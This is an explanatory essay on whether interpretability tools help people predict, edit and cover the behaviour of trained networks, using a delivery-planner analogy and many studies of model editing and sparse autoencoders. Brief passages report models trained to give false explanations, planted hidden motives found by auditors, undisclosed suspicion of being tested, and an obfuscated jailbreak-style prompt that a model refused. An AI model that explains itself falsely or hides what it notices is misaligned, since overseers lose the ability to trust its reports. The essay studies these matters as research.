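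Predicting by hand means reading the planner's parts and working out what it will choose, as with the queue. This is the best evidence that a person understands the planner, but it stops working when the search gets large.

A person can also predict a *property* of all the planner's choices, such as "the van never uses a closed bridge". In Version A, every `drive` action requires that its road not be closed, and neither driving nor unloading changes which roads are closed. No valid plan can therefore include a road that the state lists as closed. This short argument applies to every possible delivery order, including on mornings nobody has considered, but it covers only closures listed in the state.

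For Version B, the firm could test the property on past closures. If the van avoided the bridge on all of 300 randomly chosen closed mornings, the firm could be 95% confident that it takes the bridge on fewer than about 1% of such mornings, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The label doesn't improve this figure, and the figure doesn't apply to kinds of closed morning that weren't in the sample.

### Predicting agents that play Sokoban

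Chung and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of several of these approaches in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero uses a hand-written search program, while Thinker learns how to search. DRC, the type of network that Bush and colleagues studied, has no explicit search but seems to plan internally. IMPALA isn't designed to plan.

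A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Access to the agent's plan improved these predictions by similar amounts for MuZero and Thinker. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA was less useful.

This result favours explicit plans whether or not MuZero's latent states are readable, because a plan is a sequence of moves whose meanings the builders fixed. Chung and colleagues point out that explicit planners tend to follow their plans, either because the program makes them or because they learn to. But the predictor was a trained network, so the experiment shows that the plans contain information about future behaviour, not that a person could use it.

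The results for DRC and IMPALA are harder to interpret. Activity that improves prediction might contain a plan, or it might describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Bush and colleagues found one reason why even a real plan might be hard to use. They trained probes to read the DRC agent's action from one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input. The agent represents paths across the board but not when it will take each action, and it is usually unclear which planned path it will follow first. Someone with correct labels for the plan could therefore still be unable to predict a particular move, such as the fifth.

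The researchers also tried simulation, running each agent inside a learned model of the puzzle. This would almost certainly work with a perfect model, but an imperfect model's mistakes accumulate. If each simulated step has a 95% chance of being right, all five steps are right only about 77% of the time. When the researchers made the model worse, predictions of actions from explicit plans lost less accuracy than predictions from simulation.

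They also tried to predict whether the agent would soon stand on a marked tile, the experiment's closest equivalent to predicting whether the van will use the bridge. Neither approach was clearly more robust on this task. Even perfect predictions would show only what the agent is about to do this time, whereas the closed-bridge property concerns every possible morning.

### Inside information against a good reader

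Later studies have used language models and stronger baselines, and discovered representations have mostly done worse. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case listed ten fields, and the rule depended on between one and four of them. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict 90 more. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explanation. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

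| Information given with the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| no model access, but the rule's form is known | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to the decision, helped the predictor a little. Sparse autoencoders didn't help at all, probably because most of the tools reported which fields were present and their values, which the predictor could already see. Only methods that measured influence on the answer could identify the fields that mattered.

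The last row is for a simple program that had no access to the models' internals but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, a series of questions about single fields. It took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the other rows used a language model to guess the rule, but knowing the rule's form seems to have helped nearly as much as the best method of examining the internals. A reader of Version A always knows the form of the rules, because the planning language fixes it.

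Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misreported the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments, then showed a predictor the original conversation and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and a third tool, which answers questions about a model's activity, did not make the predictions any better than reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies.

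The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find motives that researchers planted by extra training. A planted motive tends to show up in the model's activity as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so the predictor learns nothing new from a tool that reports it. The predictor needs to know that this part of the prompt causes the behaviour, and the autoencoder's text included that link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

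Models' explanations of their own answers predict their behaviour somewhat better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly about topics such as medical diagnoses and staff turnover. Seeing a model's explanation of its first answer helped other models predict its second, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to predict the second answer incorrectly. GPT-5.2, for example, declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

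A language agent's written plan should be more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation after the fact, as MuZero's plan was. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents carried out their plans' steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model, they did so in 12% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks and 42% to 68% on a fourth, and they followed longer plans less often. An agent that swaps two steps fails this check, so a plan might still help with prediction when the agent breaks its order. When ordinary code controlled the sequence, the steps necessarily ran in order, and success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) found that periodic reminders, a less strict remedy, reduced violations by programming agents that had been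 told to follow a plan, although a poor plan did more harm than having none.

### Unfamiliar cases

The dispatcher most needs predictions on mornings unlike those in the record, and the evidence for looking inside the model is better in those cases. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. A probe on the model's activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 at distinguishing right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.63 when the researchers changed the currency format.

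Another method started from a variable that the model was known to use for the task. The researchers copied the variable's value from a new question into old ones that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. The method scored 0.91 on familiar questions and 0.86 after the change of currency, and was the best in 8 of 10 unfamiliar settings. It requires running the network many times, so it doesn't predict behaviour by reading the network alone. It also predicts only whether an answer will be right.

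Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the features worth watching are those that cause the behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule was that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another was that the brackets nest properly. The training examples included only strings on which the two rules agreed, and all the networks were at least 99% accurate on such examples. The networks behaved very differently from one another on strings such as `())(`, which satisfy only the first rule, and their previous behaviour would not have revealed these differences.

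Networks with components that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But networks with one common type of these components followed the rule more closely when the researchers disabled the tracking. A component can therefore help predict a network's behaviour without having the causal role that its label suggests.

This pattern appeared across a population of networks, but the delivery firm has only one Version B. To use a similar clue about ice, the firm would probably have to train many copies and see what they did on icy roads. The experiment also counts against relying on causal tests from ordinary mornings, because disabling the tracking reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percentage points but had large effects on unfamiliar ones.

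### Whether a label has to predict anything

Li and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs, whether or not they describe the real mechanism. On a strict version of this view, the dispatcher could delete any label that never improves anyone's predictions and lose nothing.

The case against this view concerns what happens after a failure. Suppose Version A sends the van to a closed bridge. The log shows that `bridge_closed` was false, so the investigators go straight to the closure feed. If it had been true, they would have examined the search program. The entry didn't help the dispatcher that morning, because the incoming data also showed the bridge as open, but it saves the investigators a lot of work. It also matters for blame, because the builder specified that the entry would be true whenever the bridge was shut, so somebody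 was responsible for keeping it accurate. Nobody took on that responsibility for a direction that an engineer found in Version B after training.

Diagnosis still involves prediction. If we blame the false entry, we predict that the van would have taken the ring road had the entry been true. An engineer can replay the morning to check. A fair test of labels should therefore include past failures with one thing changed, which is roughly what Karvonen and colleagues do with prompts. They also question how much the tools have contributed to diagnosis so far. They report that in four published cases where a natural language autoencoder suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. One case was the model that answered English questions in Russian because of faulty training data. Guessing a cause is easier than establishing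 it, however, and somebody still had to find the faulty data.

Replays can't settle some questions, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools are most valuable in such cases, and that a tool's failure where answers can be checked is a bad sign for its reliability where they can't. That seems right. A label that doesn't improve predictions can still be useful to an investigator, but it gives the dispatcher no reason to trust the van before it leaves the depot.

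## Editability as a guaranteed effect of an edit

Suppose the dispatcher hears at 7 a.m. that the city will close the bridge at 8 a.m. The planner has received no notice, so an engineer has to edit it. In Version A, the delivery planner with the hand-written map, the engineer sets `bridge_closed` to true. In Version B, the trained network, the engineer adds the direction labelled "bridge closed" to the network's activity. Either edit may send the van round the ring road that morning, but the firm also needs to know what else the edit will do.

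### Three clauses and a set of situations

An *edit guarantee* is a statement, proved or bounded, with three clauses:

- *Success:* the intended change happens.
- *Propagation:* everything that should follow from it also changes.
- *Containment:* nothing else changes.

For the van, success means no route uses the bridge. Propagation means arrival times, the order of deliveries and the list of parcels that will miss their deadline change to match. Containment means a van with no reason to cross the river keeps its route.

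The guarantee also has to state which situations it covers, such as "every delivery from this depot, at any hour". Call this set S. Let π′ be the planner after the edit and π* the planner that the firm wanted. The guarantee holds in full if

π′(x) = π*(x) for every x in S

A weaker guarantee lets the edited planner and π* differ on at most a stated share of S. Where π* matches the old planner, the equation expresses containment, and elsewhere it expresses success or propagation. Someone has to be able to specify π*, which is easy for a road map but hard for most facts about the world.

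Researchers who edit facts in language models test for much the same things. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four dimensions. Reliability (giving the new answer to the original question) and generalization (giving it to rewordings of that question) correspond to success. Portability corresponds to propagation, and locality to containment.

### Editing the hand-written map

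Version A's plan depends on three things:

plan = Search(map, goal, state)

If the search reads the map only through an interface, a fixed list of queries such as whether a road is closed and how long it takes to drive, then an edit to the map can affect the plan only by changing the answers to those queries. An engineer can find the effect by running the search again. Here the new search sends the van on the 11-minute route instead of the 7-minute one.

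The edit succeeds because the precondition of `drive` rules out closed roads, and it propagates because the search recomputes the whole plan from the new map.

The proof of containment is short. Closing a road removes some valid plans and adds none, because no action in the van's model requires a road to be closed. If a delivery's fastest plan didn't use the bridge, that plan is still valid after the edit, and no remaining plan is faster, because they were all available before. The delivery therefore keeps its route. This holds for every delivery the map can describe, including ones that nobody has tried. The proof assumes that the search always finds a fastest plan and breaks ties the same way each time. A search with a time limit might return a different route even though the old one is still the fastest.

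A contained edit can still have a large effect. With ten parcels aboard, closing the bridge might reverse the entire order of deliveries, and that whole change would be propagation.

The engineer can also edit Version B and run it again, but this shows the effect on only one morning. The argument about removing plans doesn't apply to the network, because nobody knows what else in it depends on the direction.

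### How a designed edit can fail

The derivation assumes that the plan depends on nothing besides the map, the goal and the state. Real programs often break this assumption.

To save time, the firm might store the best route for each pair of addresses. After the edit marks the bridge as closed on the map, the planner still returns the stored route across it. A plan validator would catch this, because the route violates the precondition of `drive`. But when the bridge reopens, the validator would accept the stored ring-road route, which is still valid, and the van would keep taking 11 minutes instead of 7.

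An edit might also change the van's route but leave a second copy of the fact unchanged. If the program that texts customers their delivery times has its own table of roads, the van takes the ring road while customers still expect it after 7 minutes.

A learned heuristic causes a subtler failure. On a large map, the search needs a heuristic, a quick estimate of the time remaining from each place, to explore the most promising routes first. A common method, A*, adds this estimate to the time already driven and always continues from the place with the lowest total. A* always finds the fastest route if the estimate is never too high.

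Suppose the firm trained a network to make these estimates during a long closure of the bridge. The bridge route passes a junction 2 minutes from the depot and 5 minutes from the shop. During the closure, the fastest way from the junction to the shop was back to the depot and round the ring road, which took 13 minutes. When the bridge reopens, the engineer sets `bridge_closed` to false. The search still scores the junction at 2 + 13 = 15 minutes, so it stops when it finds the 11-minute ring-road route. The van still takes the ring road, although the map is now correct and the bridge route is faster.

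The same kind of heuristic would have caused no trouble if the firm had trained it with the bridge open and then closed the bridge. Closing a road can't shorten the true travel times, so an estimate that wasn't too high before the edit isn't too high afterwards. A test that only closed roads would therefore miss the problem. MuZero is exposed to the same problem, because editing its world model wouldn't change the learned policy that guides its search.

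An engineer can find all these faults by tracing everything that the route depends on. This may be a lot of work in a large program, but the engineer at least knows what to look for. The derivation holds again once the engineer clears the stored routes after each edit, deletes the second table, and uses a heuristic that can't be too high, such as the time to drive the straight-line distance at the speed limit.

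### From rabbit to mouse

In a large language model, the nearest equivalent to changing the map is an experiment in which researchers changed a plan by editing a description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's own second line ended in "rabbit". They applied a natural language autoencoder, which turns activity into text and back again, at the line break between the two lines. The resulting text suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". They then edited the plan in three steps:

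1. They rewrote the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
2. They converted both the original and the edited text back into activity and took the difference, Δ.
3. They added this difference to the model's real activity h at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction α of the size of h, which gave h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

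The researchers give three possible reasons. The plan may act mainly at a different layer from the one they edited, it may be spread over several tokens, or the autoencoder may have reconstructed it imperfectly. They also tried replacing the activity with the version rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had established which layer mattered for planning. That comparison favours the layer explanation, although the two models differ in other ways.

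One successfully steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The edit made this almost unavoidable, since the first line was already fixed. The model dropped the rhyme and kept writing. In a designed planner, the rhyme would be part of the goal. Changing the planned word would not change that goal, so the search would reject "mouse" and look for something else.

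An edit containing the word "mouse" might also merely make the model more likely to write "mouse", without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction, and every answer was still a number. The edit mentioned only the reward, so it seems to have changed something that the choice of number depended on. However, the original behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. An edit guarantee for this model would have to be limited to a very narrow set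 of situations.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

There is far more evidence about editing facts in language models than about editing plans. The usual methods change the weights W at one or a few layers. To make a model answer "English" instead of "French" when asked for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, they take the activity k that enters the layer at the end of the actress's name. They then find an output m that would lead the model to say "English". As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, most of these methods choose the change Δ to minimise some version of

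Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖

The first sum covers the facts to change. The second covers a sample of other text, where mⱼ is the layer's existing output, and λ sets the weight of this second sum. The formula therefore rewards success on the facts to change and containment on the sample, but it has no term for propagation.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where the model stores it, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity around one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They compared this recovery with how well the editing method ROME worked at the same layer.

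At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between edit success and evidence that the fact was stored there was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8%. ROME could override a fact at almost any layer, whether or not the fact appeared to be stored there.

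A successful edit also doesn't show that a representation's label is correct. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a small language model, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple steering at those heads made the model more truthful, while steering at random heads often did nothing. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often worked just as well, and about as well as retraining the whole model. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that worked equally well, none of which the probes had rated highly.

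Successful steering of Version B is therefore very weak evidence that the network keeps its information on closures in that direction.

The best evidence that locating a fact helps with editing it comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Guo and colleagues agree that methods which trace effects on the final answer are poor guides to editing, so they instead identified the layers that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, before later layers turn it into an answer. Edits restricted to those layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, were harder to undo by retraining, and had fewer side effects. Knowing where a fact is therefore seems to help if one also knows how the model uses it. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer to the original prompt, which is easy to achieve by editing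 almost any layer, whereas Guo and colleagues checked whether the change lasted.

### Success under realistic conditions

Published tests of fact editing used to report success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an average success rate of 38.5% when they used edits to correct one model's wrong answers to ordinary questions. Most of the difference came from the method of the older tests, which fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote and ignored anything beyond the length of that answer. An edited model could pass by starting correctly, even if it would have gone on to contradict itself.

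GRACE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% on one model, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added wrong information. Storing edits separately therefore doesn't guarantee success if the rest of the network doesn't use that memory properly. *EngramEdit* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of memory and tests edits on paraphrases, unrelated questions and multi-step reasoning.

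Yang and colleagues also made edits one after another, as a firm would have to, and the average success rate was about 10% after 1,000 edits. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger ones might do better, but the flaw in the tests doesn't depend on model size. *CRANE* (2026) reports gaps of up to 98.8 percentage points between success rates in the forced test and in free writing, for models that reason about images as well as text.

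Even a model that gives the new answer may have learned only to associate a name with a word. Liu and colleagues asked edited models to complete negated sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one standard set of facts, the MEMIT method made Llama 3 8B give the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. When they edited the model with the negated sentences instead, it still gave that answer to 81.5% of ordinary prompts. MEMIT's success rate on another model was 93.4%, but that model judged the new statement true only 37.3% of the time.

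Liu and colleagues' figures are less uniform than their statement that all nine methods they tested "collapse entirely" under negation on all four sets of facts. On one of the sets, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions. They did worse on that set when the edit itself was a negated sentence, giving the unwanted answer 34% to 56% of the time. If editing a planner worked like this, writing "the bridge is not closed" into it could sometimes make it plan as if the bridge were closed.

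### What should follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested propagation directly. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Edited models still averaged between 38% and 66% on a mixture of facts that should have changed and facts that should have stayed the same. In at least 68% of the failures they examined, the model no longer gave its old answer, but it gave a wrong one or none at all. Some of the damage was therefore new error and not a failure to update. (The term "ripple effect" can mislead, because *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it for unwanted side effects that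 an editor should eliminate.)

These models are old, but *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports similar problems, with very low scores on facts that follow logically from an edited one. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the model unchanged and writing the new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, weight editing and retraining as ways to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, both of which should depend on the temperature. Weight editing mostly failed to affect the model's answers on such tasks. Prompting did affect them, but the model often abandoned the false fact when another model argued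 against it.

Retraining on 40,000 invented documents usually worked, and the change held up under argument. It was less reliable for claims that blatantly contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Retraining propagates an edit better than the other methods, but it gives the least information about where the change is, because it changes weights throughout the network.

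A better editing method couldn't fix every failure of propagation, because it is often unclear what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't settle which. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it isn't obvious where they live instead. In such cases nobody can write down π*, so nobody can check whether an edit has achieved it.

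Hase and colleagues tested editing in an artificial case with a known right answer, so unclear standards could not explain the model's failures. They trained a small language model on sentences generated from a database, then edited it with new facts. For each edit, they calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same sentences and the new fact. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's.

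Version A avoids the difficulty because its language defines what follows from a closure. The standard is clear partly because the map leaves out most of the world. It covers the edit's consequences for routes and times but doesn't cover whether the shop will lose customers.

### What should stay the same

Containment is the hardest clause to test because there is no end to the things an edit must leave unchanged. Yang and colleagues found few side effects from single edits, but the usual test covers only a limited number of unrelated questions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that edits leak most into prompts that share words with the edited one but make a different request. The van's engineer should therefore try the bridge edit on mornings when the data mention the bridge for another reason, such as a parade beside it.

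A wider search can find effects that nobody would have thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after edits made with ROME, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional yes-or-no test detected almost no change. But when the researchers compared free-form text from the original and edited models, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania or the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. It also justified harm or deception more often.

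Efforts to improve propagation can make containment worse. Slocum and colleagues had to mix ordinary web pages into their training data and mark the invented documents with a tag, because otherwise the model kept mentioning the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also improved models' use of new facts, but found that the models sometimes applied those facts where they didn't belong. In Version A, the same search that applies the closure to affected routes leaves unaffected routes alone, so the firm doesn't have to give up containment to get propagation.

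### Proof and sampling

If nobody can prove an edit guarantee for Version B, the firm can try to bound the failure rate by sampling. Suppose the edit fails in a share p of situations. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

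p ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, this gives a bound of 1%, the same as in the test on closed mornings. One failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A 1% failure rate may not be good enough, because it allows about one bad route a day if the firm's vans make 100 trips a day. To bring the bound down to one bad route a year, the firm would need about 110,000 trials without a failure. Running the network that often takes little compute, but the trials also have to be independent. A hundred trips on the same snowy morning provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

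Even for situations like those in the sample, the bound limits only the average failure rate. Suppose ice forms on one morning in 200, and the edit fails on all of those mornings and no others. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, well under the bound, and there is about a 22% chance that 300 random mornings include no ice. The edit could then pass every one of the dispatcher's tests even though it never works on ice.

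Each clause needs its own trials. Three hundred mornings on which the van avoided the closed bridge are evidence that the edit succeeds, but not evidence about vans elsewhere in the city. The trials must also be drawn at random from ordinary use. A deliberate search for side effects, like the one that found the drift into Albanian politics, is more likely to expose a failure, but if it finds none, the 3/n rule doesn't apply. And if the engineer adjusts the steering strength after seeing the results, the count has to start again.

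Successful trials of one edit also don't show that another will work. Trials of closing the bridge provide little evidence about closing the tunnel, or about closing both at once. The collapse after 1,000 edits in sequence is a reason not to assume that edits tested one at a time will work together. The proof for Version A covers any road and any number of closures, because each closure removes plans and adds none. Researchers can also prove some things about trained networks, as a later section explains.

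The firm should still test Version A on a sample of edited mornings, because the proof depends on assumptions about the program that may be false. A few hundred mornings would probably expose a stored route, since it would fail whenever the van used it, but they might well miss a second table of roads that matters only when two bridges are shut and the van is full. An engineer has to read the code to rule that out.

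## Coverage: what the labelled parts leave out

Reading all of Version A's code can reveal a second table of roads, but not a hazard the builder never thought of. Suppose that on one morning in a hundred, the river floods the approach to the bridge before the city announces a closure. Version A, the planner with the hand-written map, has no entry for water on a road, so it sends the van that way as usual. Version B, the trained network, takes the ring road because it learned during training to avoid the approach when rain is heavy and the traffic data show no cars moving there. The direction labelled "bridge closed" stays near zero, so some other, unlabelled activity must have changed the route.

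*Internal coverage* is the share of the computation behind a planner's decisions that the labelled parts account for. *External coverage* is the share of the decision-relevant features of the world that the planner represents. Version A's internal coverage is complete, because everything that affects its route is in code that people can read, but it represents only roads, driving times and closures. Version B's internal coverage is low, because its one label accounts for little of the computation, but the network may respond to features of the world that no programmer would have listed. It may also miss some features. For example, if its training included no floods, it may not have learned to avoid them.

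Internal coverage is also easier to measure. Researchers can record all of a network's activity and compare it with what the labels account for, but nobody has a complete list of the world's features to compare with a map.

### What 80% of the variance can miss

A common measure of internal coverage is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. Researchers record the network's activity h on many occasions and reconstruct it each time from the labelled parts alone, which gives an estimate ĥ. Then

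FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activity and E means the average over all the occasions. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turn activity into text and back, reached 0.6 to 0.8 in 2026.

To see what such a score can hide, suppose Version B's activity consists of four independent signals, each in its own direction:

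| Signal | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| traffic | 5.00 | 50% |
| time of day | 3.00 | 30% |
| temperature | 1.99 | 19.9% |
| flood | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The flood signal is 1 on flooded mornings and 0 otherwise. A signal that is on in a share p of cases has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. A description that covers only traffic and time of day, both perfectly, scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Adding the temperature would raise the score to 0.999, but the description would still omit the flood.

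A later layer might still multiply the flood signal by 100 and let it override everything else. Variance depends on how large a signal is and how often it changes, not on how the rest of the network uses it. A signal for a rare danger therefore adds almost nothing to the variance. If the flood came one morning in ten thousand, its signal would make up about a thousandth of a percent of the total.

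A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more useful explanations either. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, yet its explanations did best on four of five tests that checked for information researchers knew was there. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

### The unexplained remainder

Sparse autoencoders, which split activity into many features with few active at once, also tend to miss rare signals. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real networks. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best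 recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues ran these tests on autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at causal editing. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends keeping three results separate: how well an autoencoder reconstructs activity, how many known features it recovers, and whether the model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction.

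Larger autoencoders leave a smaller remainder, but some of it may never go away. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the remainder from the original activity. In the middle layers they studied, the other half stayed at a roughly constant share of the variance as autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. When they ran the model on reconstructed activity, its predictions got worse in proportion to the size of this missing part. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

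*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of each layer of a language model with sparse features that people can label, then graphs how the features active on one prompt influence the model's next word. The replacement is imperfect, so the graph also contains *error nodes* that supply what the features leave out. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers can't trace an explanation back past one. A strict score for a graph is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt, which was 0.61 in one example.

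Coverage is much worse on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They weren't surprised, because the prompt looked so unlike ordinary text. People who attack a model write prompts like this on purpose, so a good average score on ordinary text gives little assurance that the labelled parts will cover an attack.

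The score also leaves out anything the graph wasn't built to show. The method takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point (its *attention*). When Haiku had to choose which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features that were active on option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. A wrong label doesn't lower the score either. Even in two-digit addition, the researchers at first mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as "a sum ending in 5".

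### Reading a network like a program

An engineer can read a line of Version A's code and know what it does whenever it runs, while a circuit-tracing graph describes only one prompt. The network's weights, which are the same for every input, would be the closest equivalent to a program's text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson tried to read the weights of a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters.

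They rewrote the model as a set of direct connections, or *virtual weights*, between items a person can interpret: the words and word pieces in its vocabulary, positions in the text, 4,096 learned features and the possible outputs. In the original model, all these connections share a channel 256 numbers wide. Writing them out separately produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original number of parameters.

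Because the connections share a narrow channel, the model can't adjust one without disturbing others. This creates *interference weights*, connections that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse. For example, the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. An engineer who judged the connections by their size would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

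Turner and colleagues measured how much removing each connection changes the output probabilities (its *effectiveness*) and how much it worsens the predictions (its *helpfulness*). They found helpful and harmful connections at every size, but the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% barely affected the model's predictions.

Many connections remained. In a random sample, 47.6% of the connections were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to be sure of. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the connections (roughly 8 million), and preserving 99% would take 13.6% (roughly 45 million). A reader of this tiny model would have more connections to interpret than the model had parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not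 sufficient" for reading a network's global circuits. They suspect that dividing the model into different basic items would give a shorter description, but they haven't found such a division.

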